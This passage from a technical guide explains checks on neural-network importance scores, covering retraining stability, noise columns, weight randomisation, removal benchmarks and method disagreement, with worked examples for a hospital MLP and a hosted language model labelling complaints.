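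That condition matters because a single hidden unit with an S-shaped activation function can only rise or only fall as X1 grows, so it can't follow X1², which falls and then rises. The starting weights may affect which half of the curve the unit fits, and therefore the slopes.

The simulated inputs were also independent. De Oña and Garrido's slope-based scores for bus passengers' ratings were far less stable, probably because ratings of different aspects of one service are correlated and it is hard to make predictions from them. Scores from survey data may therefore rarely be as stable as those in the simulation.

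Larger networks can show the same problem. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained the network P-NET 50 times. P-NET uses the mutations of 1,013 patients to predict whether a prostate cancer has spread. Its hidden units represent genes and biological pathways, and its developers ranked these units with DeepLIFT. The retrained networks predicted about as well as the original, but in two layers the unit that ranked first in the published network typically ranked second after retraining. In another biological network, DTox, correlations between the scores from pairs of retrained networks ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. These scores are for hidden units, so they are only indirect evidence of how much input scores would vary.

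Esser-Skala and Fortelny recommend averaging over the retrained networks, which helps when the goal is to learn about the disease. But explaining the decisions of one network already in use requires that network's own scores, even if they are unusual.

A wide spread in scores can come from the measure or from the networks. To find out which, the user can give all the networks the same altered inputs, such as the rows from a shuffling test. If the outputs match but the scores don't, the measure depends on how each network represents the function, as Olden's index does. If the outputs differ, the networks use the inputs differently.

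### Adding noise and planting a signal

A second check is to add a column of random numbers to the data and train the network again. The column has no connection with the outcome, so a real input that scores no higher has not been shown to matter. A shuffled copy of a real column is convenient for this because it keeps that column's range and distribution. In the simulation by Pizarroso and colleagues, the irrelevant input X3 served this purpose, and its slopes stayed close to zero.

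One noise column is a weak standard because an irrelevant input will outscore it about half the time. With k noise columns, an irrelevant input that behaves just like them outscores them all with probability 1/(k + 1), which is 5% for 19 columns. Adding 19 columns to a small table makes the network harder to train, so it may be better to train repeatedly with one noise column at a time.

A high score for the noise column can mean that the measure is faulty or that the network has fitted chance patterns in the noise. Comparing the error on training and test data helps to distinguish these cases, because a network that has fitted noise does much better on the training data. A low score for the noise column doesn't show that the real inputs are ranked correctly.

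To test the order, the user needs data for which the correct order is known. *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013), a post on the blog *R is my friend* by the developer of NeuralNetTools, gives a simple example. It generates 10,000 rows with eight correlated inputs and makes the outcome a linear formula with random coefficients between −10 and 10, plus noise. It then trains a network with eight hidden units and computes a version of Garson's index that keeps the sign. The scores ran from −1 for X5 to 0.93 for X2, and a plot showed they were close to the true coefficients.

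The post's conclusion that the index provides reliable information goes too far, because all the effects tested were linear. The post suggests trying squared terms and interactions next. The scores are also relative, so an input that scores 0, as X1 did, most likely still has a small effect, according to the post.

A user can adapt this test by keeping the real inputs and replacing only the outcome, for example with Y = X1² + X2·X3. The inputs then keep their correlations, and the formula can include the kinds of effects the user suspects. The importance scores are informative only if the network predicts the new outcome well. If it does and the method still ranks X1 last, the method can miss such effects in the real data too.

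Control data can also show how much of a ranking comes from the network's design. P-NET's connections follow known biology, so some hidden units are linked to far more inputs than others. Esser-Skala and Fortelny first trained it on artificial inputs that all predicted the outcome perfectly, so any differences between the units' importance scores had to come from the connections. Clear differences appeared in all the retrained networks. They then trained it on the real data with shuffled outcomes. The networks could no longer predict new cases, but the scores were about as large as before and had a correlation of 0.48 with the original ones.

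They therefore took each gene's original score and subtracted its score from shuffled outcomes. AR, a gene central to prostate cancer, stayed well above zero, while TP53, a gene involved in many processes, fell below it. They also trained P-NET on four types of cancer. The correlations between the cancers' scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the subtraction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. This fits their view that the raw scores partly reflected the network's design, although subtracting a noisy quantity can lower correlations by itself. TP53's low score means only that its raw score was no higher than the design alone would produce, so the gene may still be important in cancer.

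The connections of an ordinary MLP don't favour any input, but the same control is useful for convolutional networks, where inputs near the border have fewer connections, and for any network with hand-designed connections.

### Randomising the weights

If a score describes what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this a standard check for image networks. The researchers replaced the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the pictures of important pixels before and after. Pictures from plain gradients changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals back through the ReLUs, hardly did, so they mostly showed edges in the image rather than what the network had learned.

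The check also works on the example network. Replacing the output weights of 1 and −1 with 0.3 and 0.8 changes the function substantially. Olden's index goes from 0, 2 and 0 to 2.2, −0.5 and 1.1. The unweighted form of Garson's index stays at 50%, 25% and 25%, because the output weights cancel in its formula.

Later work showed that the results need careful interpretation. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that some methods seemed insensitive because the comparison had dropped the signs of the scores. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the outcome depends on the task as well as the method. In 2023, Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomising from the output downwards leaves the early layers intact. A unit with a large output in those layers will probably still influence the randomised layers strongly, so even a good method may give similar scores before and after randomisation.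 They also showed that uninformative scores can do very well on the check. For example, random scores do well because they change every time they are generated.

The check can therefore expose a method that ignores part of the network, but passing it is little evidence that the scores are right. It is also of little use for permutation importance, which uses only the network's outputs and their errors.

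### Removing the top inputs

Another check is to remove the highest-ranked inputs, train a new network, and compare its accuracy with that of networks trained after removing the same number of inputs at random. With 20 inputs, one could remove the top five and compare the result with removing each of ten random sets of five, training several networks for each set. If removing the top five lowers accuracy no more than removing the random sets, the ranking has not identified the inputs needed for the task.

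Sara Hooker and colleagues applied this to image networks in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image did clearly better.

Such a failure doesn't prove that a method misdescribes the trained network. In the example network, removing x1 and retraining doesn't worsen performance, even though x1 has the largest root mean square slope and that slope is correct. The same happens when a removed input has a duplicate. The check suits rankings meant to answer the fourth question, which is about a new network, but it can be unfair to other rankings. It has another weakness with images, which Rong and colleagues described in 2022. The outline of the removed pixels can reveal what the image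 shows, so a new network may learn from that outline.

### When methods agree or disagree

Two methods may agree because they share a mistake. On the example network, Garson's index, Gedeon's measure and the sum of absolute first-layer weights all give 50%, 25% and 25%, but this ranking is not the right answer to any of the four questions. Adding small noise and computing the root mean square slope also give the same ranking as each other, because they are mathematically bound to. Their agreement can confirm that the code works, but it gives no information about larger changes.

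In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues studied how often methods disagree. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreement in their work. They then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and several based on gradients, on tables, text and images, and found that the methods often disagreed. When they showed people conflicting explanations, many chose between them using personal rules of thumb.

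One of their measures is the share of inputs that two methods both place in their top k. On the example network, the root mean square slope and permutation importance have the same top two, so their agreement is 100%, although they rank x1 and x2 in opposite orders. The result should also be compared with chance, because two random rankings share on average k/p of their top k, which is 67% for two of three inputs and 25% for five of 20.

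*Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* compares three methods of measuring importance. Its networks classify a three-dimensional mathematical space from a series of 10,000 whole numbers computed from it. A single position in the series means little to a mathematician, so the researchers trained a second network to predict the first one's class scores from ten quantities that they understood. They measured the importance of those ten with gradients, permutation importance and SHAP, repeated this with several random starts, and averaged the ranks.

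In one task, all three methods ranked the average gap between the series' non-zero terms first. In another, recognising spaces called homology spheres, each method ranked a different input first. A matrix describes each space, which is by definition a homology sphere if the matrix's determinant is 1 or −1. Gradients ranked the determinant first, SHAP ranked it second, and permutation importance left it out of its top three in favour of quantities computed from the matrix's eigenvalues. The researchers attribute this to the network combining the determinant with substitutes that usually correlate with it, so knowing the definition isn't enough to tell what the network uses.

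Gradients also ranked the largest number in the series highly, but the other two methods did not. The researchers checked this by leaving the quantity out and by predicting from it alone, and neither test found it as important as the gradients did. A likely reason for the mismatch is that a few of these numbers are enormous. They dominate the standard deviation, so after standardising, the input hardly varies across most rows, and even a steep slope has little effect on the output in those rows.

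Methods can agree on which input matters most even when the network they are applied to is inaccurate. For one family of spaces, all three methods ranked the eigenvalue closest to zero as the most important input. But the second network explained on average only 19% of the variation in the first network's scores on new data, and this figure varied greatly between runs. All three methods were therefore measuring importance in a poor copy of the first network, and *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* calls the rankings only suggestive.

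A simpler model's average agreement with a network can also hide errors. In another family, a model that used only the determinant matched the classifier on 92% of cases, with the two classes weighted equally. On the 5% of cases where the classifier was least certain, the model matched it 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When a simpler model is used to explain a network, its agreement on close cases is worth checking separately.

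### A small network on a table

Suppose a hospital has an MLP with two hidden layers that predicts how long patients will stay. It uses 12 columns of data, two of them yes-or-no, and the hospital wants to know which columns the model's accuracy depends on.

This is the third question, so the main method is permutation importance. With 500 test patients and 20 shuffles of each column, it takes 12 × 20 × 500 + 500 = 120,500 runs, which is quick for such a small network. The second method is the root mean square slope times the standard deviation. For the yes-or-no columns, the difference between the outputs at 1 and 0 replaces the slope.

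If a column scores high on slopes but low on shuffling, the hospital can plot ICE curves to check whether the output flattens after a short rise. If two columns are strongly correlated, it should also shuffle them together. It can then train ten more networks from different starts, each with one noise column. If a column matters in the hospital's own network but in few of the others, the report should present this as a fact about that network, not about patients.

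If the hospital wanted to stop collecting a column, it would be asking the fourth question. Answering it would mean training five networks with all the columns and five without each column in turn, 65 networks in total. The spread within each group of five shows how much the error could vary because of the starting weights alone.

### A transformer behind an interface

Suppose a company uses a hosted language model to label complaints as urgent or not, and receives only the label. The company wants to know which sentences in one complaint led to the label "urgent".

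This is the second question, and the available access rules out methods that need weights, gradients, relevance propagation or retraining. Shapley values are still possible if the units are sentences instead of tokens. A seven-sentence complaint, plus one irrelevant sentence that the company adds as a noise check, has 2⁸ = 256 coalitions, which is few enough to evaluate them all without sampling.

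If the labels are partly random, the company can ask about each coalition ten times and use the share of "urgent" answers. That takes 2,560 queries, or $25.60 at one cent each. Each Shapley value averages over many coalitions, so its standard error is at most about 4 percentage points. The added sentence should then score within a few points of zero.

Deleting sentences can leave text that no customer would write. As a second method, the company can replace each missing sentence with a neutral one of similar length and compute the values again. If the ranking changes, it depends on what replaces the missing sentences, and the report should give both rankings. Leaving out one sentence at a time would be a poor second method because the 256 queries already include those cases.

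The company can't retrain the model, but it can plant a signal through the instructions. It can ask the model to answer "urgent" only if the text mentions a gas leak, and add a sentence that mentions one. If the model follows the instruction every time, the exact Shapley value of that sentence is 1 and that of every other sentence is 0, so any other result points to a mistake in the calculation. This tests the procedure but doesn't show how the model handles ordinary complaints. The provider may change the model without notice, so the company should record the date and the model's version, and repeat some of the queries before relying on the scores later.
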